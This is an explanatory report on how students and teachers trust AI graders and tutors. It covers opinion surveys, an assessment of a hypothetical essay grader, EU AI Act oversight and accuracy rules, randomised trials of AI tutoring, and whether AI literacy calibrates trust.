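Students' opinions are a tempting substitute for these checks because they are easy to collect. Orgill and colleagues tested whether telling students about a grader changes those opinions. They randomly assigned 155 students on an introductory computing course to two groups. Both groups wrote short explanations of code and got marks and comments from the GPT-4 grader. The 74 students in the control group knew only that an AI was marking their work.

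The other 81 read that the developers had tested the grader on real student answers, that it was about as accurate as human graders, and that it judged answers by overall meaning rather than key words. They also read that it was occasionally wrong, so they should feel free to reword an answer it rejected. They took a short quiz on this information, and each exercise showed the grader's accuracy on that question and the number of answers used to calculate it.

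Afterwards, students rated statements on a scale from −2 (disagree) to 2 (agree).

| Statement, shortened | Given information | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The grading was accurate | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| The feedback was helpful | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| I like this grader | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| I would like it to help me prepare for exams | 1.07 | 0.95 |
| I would like it to grade my exams | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| I would rather wait a week for a human grader | −0.02 | −0.05 |

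Only the difference in perceived accuracy was statistically significant. Orgill and colleagues compared the groups on nine statements, and if the answers were unrelated, there would be a 37 per cent chance of finding at least one significant difference by luck. The effect is still plausible, because the researchers had just told one group that the grader was accurate. They didn't test whether these students became better at recognising a wrong mark, so the experiment can't show that the information calibrated their trust.

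Believing the grader was more accurate didn't make students keener to have it mark their exams. Orgill and colleagues suggest this was because the students were already used to automated marking and could appeal to the course staff. Some of the 97 students who answered the open questions (44 in the control group and 53 in the other) were happy to use the grader for practice but wanted a person to check real grades. In about a quarter of each group's answers, students complained that the grader was too strict.

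In Riahi and colleagues' study, 27 students compared ChatGPT's assessment of their projects with one a teaching assistant had already given them. On a five-point scale, they rated ChatGPT's assessment 4.2 for fairness, 4.08 for consistency and 4.03 for trust. Yet 60 per cent thought the teaching assistant's feedback was fairer, even though ChatGPT had given higher grades, and 55 per cent trusted the teaching assistant's feedback more. ChatGPT's feedback was clearer and more transparent according to 57 per cent of the students.

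A school that asked only about the AI would have seen consistently high ratings and missed the preference for a person. However, 60 per cent of 27 students is about 16 people, and the true share among similar students could plausibly be from 41 to 76 per cent. The students also knew which feedback came from the AI, which may have influenced them. Neither study can show whether a grader is fair, because no student sees how it treats everyone else.

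### The assessment in one table

The table lists what the school would need to know about the imaginary grader. The Massachusetts fault is a guide to what can go wrong in use.

| | What is judged | What evidence counts | Who can gather it | How soon errors show | What overtrust costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Performance** | Whether grades match those of experienced markers | Agreement on the school's own essays, beside the markers' agreement with each other. So far: 57 of 60 typed essays right, 23 of 40 handwritten | The school, with two markers | When someone re-marks the essay, which may be never | About 20 wrong grades per 100 if teachers accept them all |
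| **Operation** | Whether the system works the same way each day, and whether people find and fix faults | Repeated runs, notices of updates, fault records | Teachers for repeated runs, the supplier for the rest | In Massachusetts, when a teacher compared essays with scores. The repair took until early August | One fault can spread widely, as it did to about 1,400 essays in 145 districts |
| **Ethics** | Whether pupils get acceptable treatment | Errors by group, terms for the use of essays, appeals that pupils can use in time. So far: grade too low on 13 of 40 handwritten essays and 1 of 60 typed | The school for errors by group, auditors for the use of data | After enough essays from each group. Misuse of data may never show | Pupils bear it, in lower sets, lost privacy or false accusations from a bundled detector of AI-written text |

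On this evidence, the school could reasonably use the grader for typed practice essays once it has seen the contract, but it shouldn't let the grader decide final grades on handwritten essays.

### Whether strengths can make up for weaknesses

The supplier might reply that the grader's speed and its accuracy on typed essays make up for its faults. Strengths on one dimension sometimes do compensate for weaknesses on another. The share of pupils who end up with a wrong grade depends on both performance and operation:

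wrong final grades = error rate × share of errors that nobody corrects

If a grader gets 20 per cent of grades wrong and the school corrects nine errors in ten, 2 per cent of final grades are wrong. If a grader gets only 5 per cent wrong but the school corrects one error in ten, 4.5 per cent of final grades are wrong. The less accurate grader leads to better results here because the school corrects a larger share of its errors. A low error rate can also reduce that share, since teachers who rarely find an error may stop looking.

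Accuracy can't compensate for every ethical fault in this way. If the supplier sells pupils' essays, grading another five essays in a hundred correctly does nothing to restore their privacy. The gain and the loss also fall on different people, which an average doesn't show. Suppose one grader scores 95 for performance, 90 for operation and 20 for ethics, and another scores 70, 65 and 65. The first has the higher average, at 68 against 67, so a school that ranked products by their average would buy it. Giving ethics more weight could reverse the order, but the ranking would then depend on the choice of weights, and the supplier will have its own preference about those.

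A minimum standard for each dimension prevents this. For final grades, the school might require that the system's grades match its markers' grades at least as closely as the markers' grades match each other, that the supplier announce every update, that nobody use the essays for other purposes without consent, and that a teacher re-mark any essay on request. The standards could be lower for practice drafts, where a wrong grade does less harm. The school should write them down before it sees a demonstration, because people easily lower a standard for a product they already like.

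The best argument against fixed minimums is that someone still has to mark the essays if the school rejects the AI grader. Suppose the school allows at most 10 per cent of grades to be wrong, the AI grader gets 12 per cent wrong, and teachers marking late at night get 15 per cent wrong. Rejecting the AI grader would leave pupils with more wrong grades. Riahi and colleagues note that human marking varies between markers, and that some students see AI as more objective. Pupils may also wait weeks for a teacher's comments, and by then they have moved on to another book.

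This is a good reason to hold human marking to the same accuracy standard, and to compare the two if neither meets it. A school that has never re-marked a sample of its teachers' grades doesn't know which is worse. But the argument doesn't apply to every standard. It can't excuse a supplier that sells essays, because tired teachers don't do that. Error rates also don't show how widely errors spread. A faulty system can misjudge pupils across a state in the same week, while one exhausted teacher misjudges only some of her own pupils.

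The school could follow the Massachusetts method for grade 10 and have both a teacher and the machine mark every essay, with another teacher deciding when they disagree. That last step is an addition, since DESE's guide doesn't say how it settles disagreements. If teachers are right on 85 per cent of pass-or-fail verdicts, the machine is right on 80 per cent, and their errors are independent, this would cut wrong verdicts from 15 to about 7 per cent and require 29 extra readings per 100 essays. The real gain would be smaller, because some essays are hard for everyone, and it would vanish if teachers saw the machine's verdict before forming their own.

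### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets separate requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, so a supplier can't use high accuracy to excuse poor human oversight. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview, names the scoring of exams as a high-risk use. The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* gives more detailed examples:

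- A system that proposes grades for work that counts towards a final evaluation is high-risk.
- A learning assistant that reports on pupils' progress is also high-risk if teachers use its reports to help decide end-of-term grades.
- A pronunciation tool that gives pupils feedback and plays no part in grades is outside the category.
- A tool that looks back over teachers' grading and flags odd patterns for a person to investigate is exempt.

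The essay grader would therefore be high-risk in an EU school because it proposes grades, even though the teacher can change every one. It would probably fall outside that category if the school used it only for feedback on practice drafts, but not if a teacher began using that feedback to set grades. These examples are guidance rather than law, and the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) states that its list of examples is not exhaustive.

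*Article 15*, which the European Commission publishes online, requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout its life. The system's instructions must state its accuracy and how the supplier measured it. The school could then compare that figure with the result of its own test. But Article 15 sets no minimum accuracy, and a single overall figure would hide the grader's weakness on handwriting.

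**Human oversight.** The European Commission's *Article 14* requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. This is a modest aim, because warnings have sometimes made people follow AI less without helping them pick out its errors. The school is responsible for some of the measures. If a head teacher allows only ten minutes to review a class set, reviewers may not have time to use even a well-designed override button.

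**Explanation of decisions.** The European Commission's *Article 86* gives people a right to a clear explanation of a decision's main elements and the AI system's role in it. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. An exam grade that costs a pupil a university place might qualify, but a homework grade probably wouldn't. As the system's user, the school must provide the explanation, and it would need enough information from the supplier to do so. Article 86 doesn't itself entitle the pupil to a new grade.

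Most of this isn't in force yet. In 2026 the EU postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as grading, partly because the technical standards were late, according to an October 2026 update to the European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The dates below come from the amended text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*.

| Rule | Applies from | In force in December 2026? |
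|---|---|---|
| Ban on emotion recognition in schools | 2 February 2025 | Yes |
| Right to an explanation (Article 86) | 2 August 2026 | Yes, but its effect on grading is uncertain |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | 2 December 2027 for grading systems | No |
| Declared accuracy (Article 15) | 2 December 2027 for grading systems | No |

The amendments didn't postpone the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the Act, and the law firm Steptoe confirms that duties the amendments don't address keep their original dates. But the right covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rules that define which systems are high-risk don't apply to grading until December 2027. Until then, a school could argue that its grader isn't legally high-risk, so a pupil who asks for an explanation can't be sure of getting one.

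Until the other rules apply, an EU school can write the same demands into its contract. The European Commission's updated guidelines for teachers and school leaders also cover high-risk systems and human oversight, but they are not binding, according to Digital Watch's *AI education guidelines updated by European Commission*. Most of the technical standards that would spell out the Act's requirements are unfinished. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on how suppliers manage quality.

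## What teachers and students trust, and whether teaching improves it

An AI tutor can answer every question correctly without helping a student learn the subject. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, describe an experiment in which Bastani and others gave high school students unrestricted access to GPT-4. The students solved more practice problems with it but did worse on later exams taken without it. A version limited to tutor-style guidance avoided this harm.

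Trusting a tutor to answer correctly is therefore different from trusting it to teach, though both are kinds of performance trust. Suppose a pupil uses the essay grader's comments to fix her draft. Her teacher could check every comment and find it sound, but the pupil might still be unable to write a better essay in an exam.

To measure the effect, someone has to test pupils without the AI and compare them with similar pupils who never had it. *StudentBench* (2026) did this for the GRE, an admissions test for American graduate schools. It assigned students to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor, and calculated

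learning gain = score after tutoring − score before

The gains from AI and human tutoring were equivalent. The group without a tutor provides a needed comparison, because people may improve without tutoring. If tutored pupils rise from 50 to 62 per cent and untutored pupils rise from 50 to 58, the tutor's effect is 4 points, although the tutored pupils see a gain of 12.

### Three trials with different results

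Three trials published in 2026 tested AI tutors in ordinary courses and got a clear gain, a small gain and a loss.

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial with 1,763 pupils in 48 maths classrooms in Sierra Leone. Half the classrooms used Guided Learning, a feature of the Gemini chatbot, in half of their maths lessons for eight weeks. Teachers set the objectives and wrote starter questions, pupils worked with Gemini in pairs, and the teacher then led a class discussion. The Gemini classrooms gained 0.26 standard deviations more than the others, roughly enough to move a pupil from the 50th to the 60th percentile.

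Google was testing its own product, but it registered its plan in advance and hired an outside firm to set the tests and score them without knowing who had used Gemini. The result is still imprecise, with a plausible range from 0.03 to 0.49. Stronger pupils gained more. If this trend holds across the whole range, a pupil who started one standard deviation below average gained only about 0.06.

Oreopoulos and Low followed 18 middle schools in Tennessee for two years. In randomly chosen grades, pupils who were behind in maths spent their daily remedial sessions on Khan Academy, an online practice platform, with its AI tutor, Khanmigo. Khanmigo gave hints but withheld answers. Other grades had their usual remedial lessons, some of which used practice software without a chatbot. Khan Academy with Khanmigo raised scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year.

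Oreopoulos and Low found that these gains were about what Khan Academy would produce without the AI. That comparison relies on separate research that did not assign pupils at random, so it doesn't prove the tutor added nothing. But the tutor probably added little, judging by pupils' messages. Almost all of them tried Khanmigo, yet the typical pupil wrote to it on only a third of practice days, and in only 17 per cent of exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. About one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

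In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, stresses a different figure from the same paper, an estimated gain of 0.14 from a full year of active participation. Quoting it is reasonable because some pupils left the remedial sessions once they had improved. However, it covers the practice and the tutor together, so it is no evidence that the tutor works.

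In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (October 2026), Liu, Sweet and colleagues reported a trial with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors at a US university. Among sections of the same course, students with access to the tutor got final grades 0.37 standard deviations lower, which would move a median student to about the 36th percentile. Their activity on the course's online platform was 0.90 standard deviations lower. Across all courses, the difference in activity was about the same, but the difference in grades was 0.29 standard deviations and not statistically significant by the usual standard. The trial therefore provides stronger evidence that students did less than that they learned less.

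| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | US university |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Junior secondary pupils | Middle school pupils behind in maths | Undergraduates in several subjects |
| How they used the tutor | In pairs, in lessons that teachers planned | Alone, mostly when they chose to ask | Through their course, with access to the tutor |
| Measure of learning | Outside maths test | District's maths test | Final course grade |
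| Effect in standard deviations | +0.26 | +0.06 to +0.08 a year | −0.37 in the same course |

The trials differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered. The gap between Sierra Leone and Tennessee may be partly due to chance, since the plausible range for Sierra Leone includes Tennessee's result. But the amount of use probably contributed. In Sierra Leone, 69 per cent of pupils in the Gemini classrooms completed the 12 hours Google had asked for, because their teachers built lessons around Gemini. In Tennessee, students had to attend the sessions but could choose whether to ask for help. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat, "The issue is that most students don't use it [as a good tutor]."

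A tutor's effect may also depend on what it replaces. Liu and colleagues suggest that access to the tutor reduced students' engagement with other course activities. If some of those activities counted towards the grade, skipping them would also lower grades regardless of how much students learned. In Sierra Leone, where qualified teachers are scarce, Gemini replaced ordinary instruction, though a teacher still ran the lesson.

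Other trials suggest that AI tutoring does not generally harm university students. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) covered 7,200 students in 55 science and mathematics classes. Instructors built their own AI tools and adjusted them as students responded, and students did better on assessments taken without AI, such as supervised paper exams. *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) reports an experiment in which 334 university students prepared for an exam that paid them for good results. Access to an AI tutor raised their scores by 0.23 standard deviations.

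Fischer and colleagues also found that unrestricted access worked better than a version that made students read on their own first. In Bastani's experiment, the restricted version was safer, but it limited what the tutor would do for students, not when they could use it. A school can't assume that every restriction will protect learning.

The effect is also hard to see while pupils are working. In another experiment in the Tennessee district, Oreopoulos and others found that AI help made pupils more accurate on the next question, but its effect on a test a week later was small and uncertain. A pupil who judges the tutor by how the exercise went will probably overrate it. Teachers can also misjudge AI if they go by the time it saves them. *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price* (Barshay, 2026) reports on a trial that found that teachers' use of AI can undermine learning.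 Students said AI-assisted classes felt less interesting, enjoyable and important.

### What surveys of teachers and students measure

The surveys of teachers and students mostly concern AI in general, so they can't show whether anyone trusts a particular AI tutor too much. They also define trust in different ways.

| Survey | People | What the questions cover | What they omit |
|---|---|---|---|
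| US instructors (2025) | 178 at one university | Efficiency, personalised learning, enthusiasm, accuracy, misinformation, mental health, effects on students' skills and creativity | Privacy, fairness, dependable operation |
| Croatian university (2025) | 823 students and staff | Accuracy, privacy, harm | Dependable operation, effect on learning |
| Edinburgh students (2025) | 115 | Expertise, predictability, transparency, human-likeness, ease of use, risk, reputation | Effect on learning |

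The first survey, *Understanding the Practices, Perceptions, and (Dis)Trust of Generative AI among Instructors* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), comes closest to addressing the effect on learning. Its 12 statements, six measuring trust and six measuring distrust, include "Using GenAI enhances student problem-solving skills" and the worry that heavy use degrades students' own skills. Lyu and colleagues found that high trust didn't necessarily go with low distrust.

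The choice of statements may partly explain that result. The trust statements are mainly about benefits to teaching, such as making instructors more efficient, and accuracy appears only among the distrust statements. An instructor who believes that AI saves her time but makes her students less willing to solve problems themselves would score high on both scales without having mixed feelings about either question. The survey also dates from March 2024, and fewer than a fifth of the roughly 1,000 instructors invited gave complete answers.

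*Trust in Generative AI Tools* (2025), the Croatian study, defines trust as the belief that AI is accurate, protects privacy and won't cause harm ("nonmaliciousness"). It measures each belief with one statement and averages the three ratings, so a high rating for accuracy can hide distrust over privacy.

The answers give a reason to treat trust in accuracy separately. Trust in privacy and trust in harmlessness correlated at 0.67, but each correlated with trust in accuracy at only about 0.5. The paper suggests that future research could separate functional trust from ethical trust, which is close to the distinction between performance and ethics. However, with only three statements, the evidence for two separate kinds of trust is weak.

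The study's abstract lists frequency of use, length of use and self-rated skill as predictors of trust. When all the factors were analysed together, only frequency predicted it, and the full set explained 8.5 per cent of the variation in trust. The paper presents the link with frequent use as support for the view that people learn appropriate trust through experience. But the study did not compare respondents' trust with the accuracy of the tools, and people who already trust AI may use it more.

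*What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (Bouyzourn and Birch, 2025), the Edinburgh survey, also found that frequent users trusted ChatGPT more, averaging 3.43 out of 5 compared with 2.85 for the others. Ratings of its expertise and ethical risk predicted overall trust best, while human-likeness and reputation had no significant effect. *Understanding Human-AI Trust in Education* (Pitts and Motamedi, 2025) found a larger role for human-like qualities. Students who trusted a chatbot much as they would a person were more willing to depend on it. Trusting it as a piece of technology was more closely linked to finding it useful and planning to use it.

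*Trust in AI* (2026), a newer questionnaire for online distance learners, has 21 statements in five groups. Its developers tested it on 837 students and found no significant link between trust and grades, or between trust and how often students used the system. The result on use differs from the Croatian and Edinburgh ones, perhaps because distance learners have to use their course's system whether or not they trust it.

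The lack of a link between trust and grades is unsurprising. Yazan and colleagues found that, on factual questions, trust helps when the AI is right and hurts when it is wrong. These effects can cancel out, and grades also depend on much besides AI. A school therefore can't use high trust as a sign of good learning, but the missing link doesn't show that misplaced trust is harmless.

**Teachers' trust.** Viberg and others (2025) surveyed teachers in six countries. Zammit, Colombo and colleagues (2026), in *Teachers' Role in Fostering Digital Trust and Mediating Ethical Engagement*, cite the study as evidence that age, gender and teaching experience don't predict trust strongly. Haritz and colleagues, apparently describing the same survey, say it found "more calibrated trust" among teachers who understood AI better and felt more able to use it. A survey of perceived benefits and concerns can't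 show how well calibrated trust is, because it doesn't measure how well the AI worked.

Zammit and colleagues also describe a questionnaire for schoolteachers that Nazaretsky and others developed in 2022. It covers AI's perceived benefits, teachers' confidence in using it, and their concerns about transparency, the loss of human judgement and AI's lack of emotional understanding. Teachers often saw AI's potential for teaching but distrusted its opacity. Across several studies, they trusted human expertise more than AI even when the AI's output was demonstrably accurate. This is undertrust if accuracy is the only consideration, but it may be reasonable if teachers are also thinking about who will notice that a pupil is upset.

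### Whether learners notice a tutor's errors

Learners are badly placed to catch an AI tutor's mistakes, because they use the tutor for things they don't yet know. Haritz and colleagues cite research in which students struggled with basic ways of checking AI answers and had significant misconceptions about how accurate AI was. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, psychology students followed an always-wrong chatbot as readily as an always-right one when nobody told them the answers, so learners may be able to tell little about a tutor's accuracy from the conversation itself.

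Made-up references are easier to detect than wrong explanations. One of the four students Bouyzourn and Birch interviewed, a postgraduate in biomedical AI, had begun to trust ChatGPT for gathering information. Then he looked up its references and found that they didn't exist. He didn't need to be an expert to discover this, because a library search was enough. A student can't check a plausible but wrong explanation of photosynthesis that way.

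Citation was among the tasks that students in the Edinburgh survey trusted ChatGPT with least, which suggests they knew about the problem with references. The students who trusted its references most also tended to trust it most overall. Bouyzourn and Birch see this as a sign of automation bias, but it could equally mean that some students are generally more trusting. The survey didn't test whether any students accepted a false reference.

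The direction of an error matters too. In Li and others' grading experiment, students were less suspicious when wrong answers were marked right, and these were the errors that harmed their learning. A student whose wrong answer is marked right has less reason to check it than one whose right answer is marked wrong.

An undetected error can also distort how a learner judges later answers. Suppose an AI tutor tells a pupil that any comparison using "like" is a metaphor. The next day it correctly calls such a comparison a simile, and she concludes that it has made a mistake. She undertrusts the second answer because she overtrusted the first. Her teacher would have to ask what she believes to discover this, because in a record of her conversations with the tutor she might just seem to have become more critical.

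Classroom discussion gives pupils and teachers another chance to catch errors. In the Sierra Leone lessons, two pupils shared each device and the teacher ended by summarising the main points, so a pupil who had picked up something false might have heard it corrected. Google tested the arrangement as a whole, so its result can't show how much the discussions contributed.

### Whether AI literacy calibrates trust

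If people misjudge AI because they don't know how it works, teaching them should help. Haritz and colleagues make this argument for machine learning, in which programs learn from examples. To trust a system to the right degree, people need a roughly accurate picture of what it can do, when it tends to succeed and how it fails. But schools often teach machine learning without showing how it works. Haritz and colleagues cite a review in which 69 of 89 classroom activities on learning from labelled examples had pupils use a model without changing how it worked.

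Their alternative, called ICE-T, has three parts. Pupils meet an idea through action, pictures and symbols. They progress from using a system to modifying it and then creating one. They also explain why the system behaves as it does. In one example, pupils sort animal cards by physical features, draw the sorting rules as a tree, and then write them as a program. A pupil who has built such a program may understand why it misclassifies an animal unlike any on the cards. She could then see the mistake as a limit of the examples rather than a reason to reject the program altogether.

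This proposal is plausible, but Haritz and colleagues call the connection between ICE-T and calibrated trust theoretical and say that researchers still need to test it in classrooms. Much of their support comes from research on adults who used finished algorithms to make decisions. For example, Dietvorst and colleagues measured people's reluctance to use an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. Haritz and colleagues added the explanation that these people lacked a good mental model of the algorithm.

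People are more willing to use an algorithm they can adjust, and Haritz and colleagues also take this as a reason to let pupils modify systems. But that willingness is an improvement only if the system is good. Changing a few settings may make a pupil comfortable with a poor system and lead her to trust it too much.

Haritz and colleagues also suggest that trust follows an upside-down U as knowledge of AI increases. Beginners tend to reject algorithms, people with moderate AI literacy have the best-calibrated trust, and very experienced users may rely on AI too much. They call this pattern consistent but cite only one study, which is about public trust in AI's abilities. To establish the pattern, researchers would have to compare trust with accuracy at each level of knowledge, because measuring trust alone doesn't show how well calibrated it is.

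The claim about beginners also conflicts with other results. In the Edinburgh survey, students who didn't understand how language models work, or weren't sure, trusted ChatGPT more than those who said they understood (3.35 versus 3.06 out of 5). In Spillner and colleagues' experiment, people with no AI experience who saw text explanations followed wrong suggestions almost as often as right ones. Beginners may well reject some algorithms, but many seem to believe chatbots readily.

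The claim about experts is easier to defend if familiarity differs from understanding. Frequent users in Edinburgh trusted ChatGPT more, while those who said they understood it trusted it less. Haritz and colleagues similarly suggest that heavy users over-rely on AI because they have used it a lot without learning how it fails. If so, the kind of knowledge matters, and there is no reason to stop teaching people once they reach the middle of the scale.

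**What researchers have measured.** Studies of AI literacy have found that it goes with more trust, less trust or neither:

- Zammit and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Lucas and others in which teachers who knew more about AI trusted it considerably more.
- Haritz and colleagues cite a study in which general digital literacy raised trust in medical AI while AI literacy lowered it.
- They also cite a survey of people in the United States, Spain and Chile in which AI literacy had no direct effect on trust in AI-written news.

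These results needn't conflict, because the people and systems were different. But none of them shows that trust was well calibrated. If a teacher trusts AI less after a course on it, that is an improvement only if she trusted AI too much before.

The most relevant experiment that Haritz and colleagues cite is by Chiang and Yin (2022), who gave ordinary people short lessons on machine learning and then studied how they relied on a model's predictions. Haritz and colleagues report that the lessons made people more likely to rely on models that performed well and to hold back when the output was uncertain or flawed. This is better evidence than a questionnaire because it shows what people did with good and bad predictions. But the participants were adults making decisions, so the experiment doesn't show that a school course would help pupils catch a chatbot's mistakes. It also doesn't show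 that the effect would last until the next term.

A school could test this itself by giving pupils a mix of right and wrong answers from its AI tutor before and after a course, and giving the same tests to another class that doesn't take the course. Suppose the tutor is right 90 times in 100. The table shows how two courses could both make pupils more sceptical but have very different results.

| | Before | After course A | After course B |
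|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 90% | 80% | 88% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 70% | 60% | 40% |
| Right answers accepted, per 100 answers | 81 | 72 | about 79 |
| Wrong answers accepted, per 100 answers | 7 | 6 | 4 |

Course A leads pupils to reject nine more right answers for every extra wrong one they reject. It has made them more suspicious of everything, much as a general warning does. Course B leads them to reject about two more right answers for every three extra wrong ones. A questionnaire might show lower trust after both courses, and both would look successful on a test that used only wrong answers.

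Teachers would need preparation before running a course like B, because, as Zammit and colleagues point out, a teacher can trust AI enough to use it herself without being ready to guide her pupils' judgement. They also note that many teachers learn about AI in fragments. The course might work better if it were about the AI tutor the pupils use. Cabrera and colleagues helped people catch an AI's errors by telling them which kinds of cases it tended to get wrong, a narrower lesson than how machine learning works. A teacher could do the same with a collection of the tutor's real mistakes, though she would have to check after each update that it still makes them.
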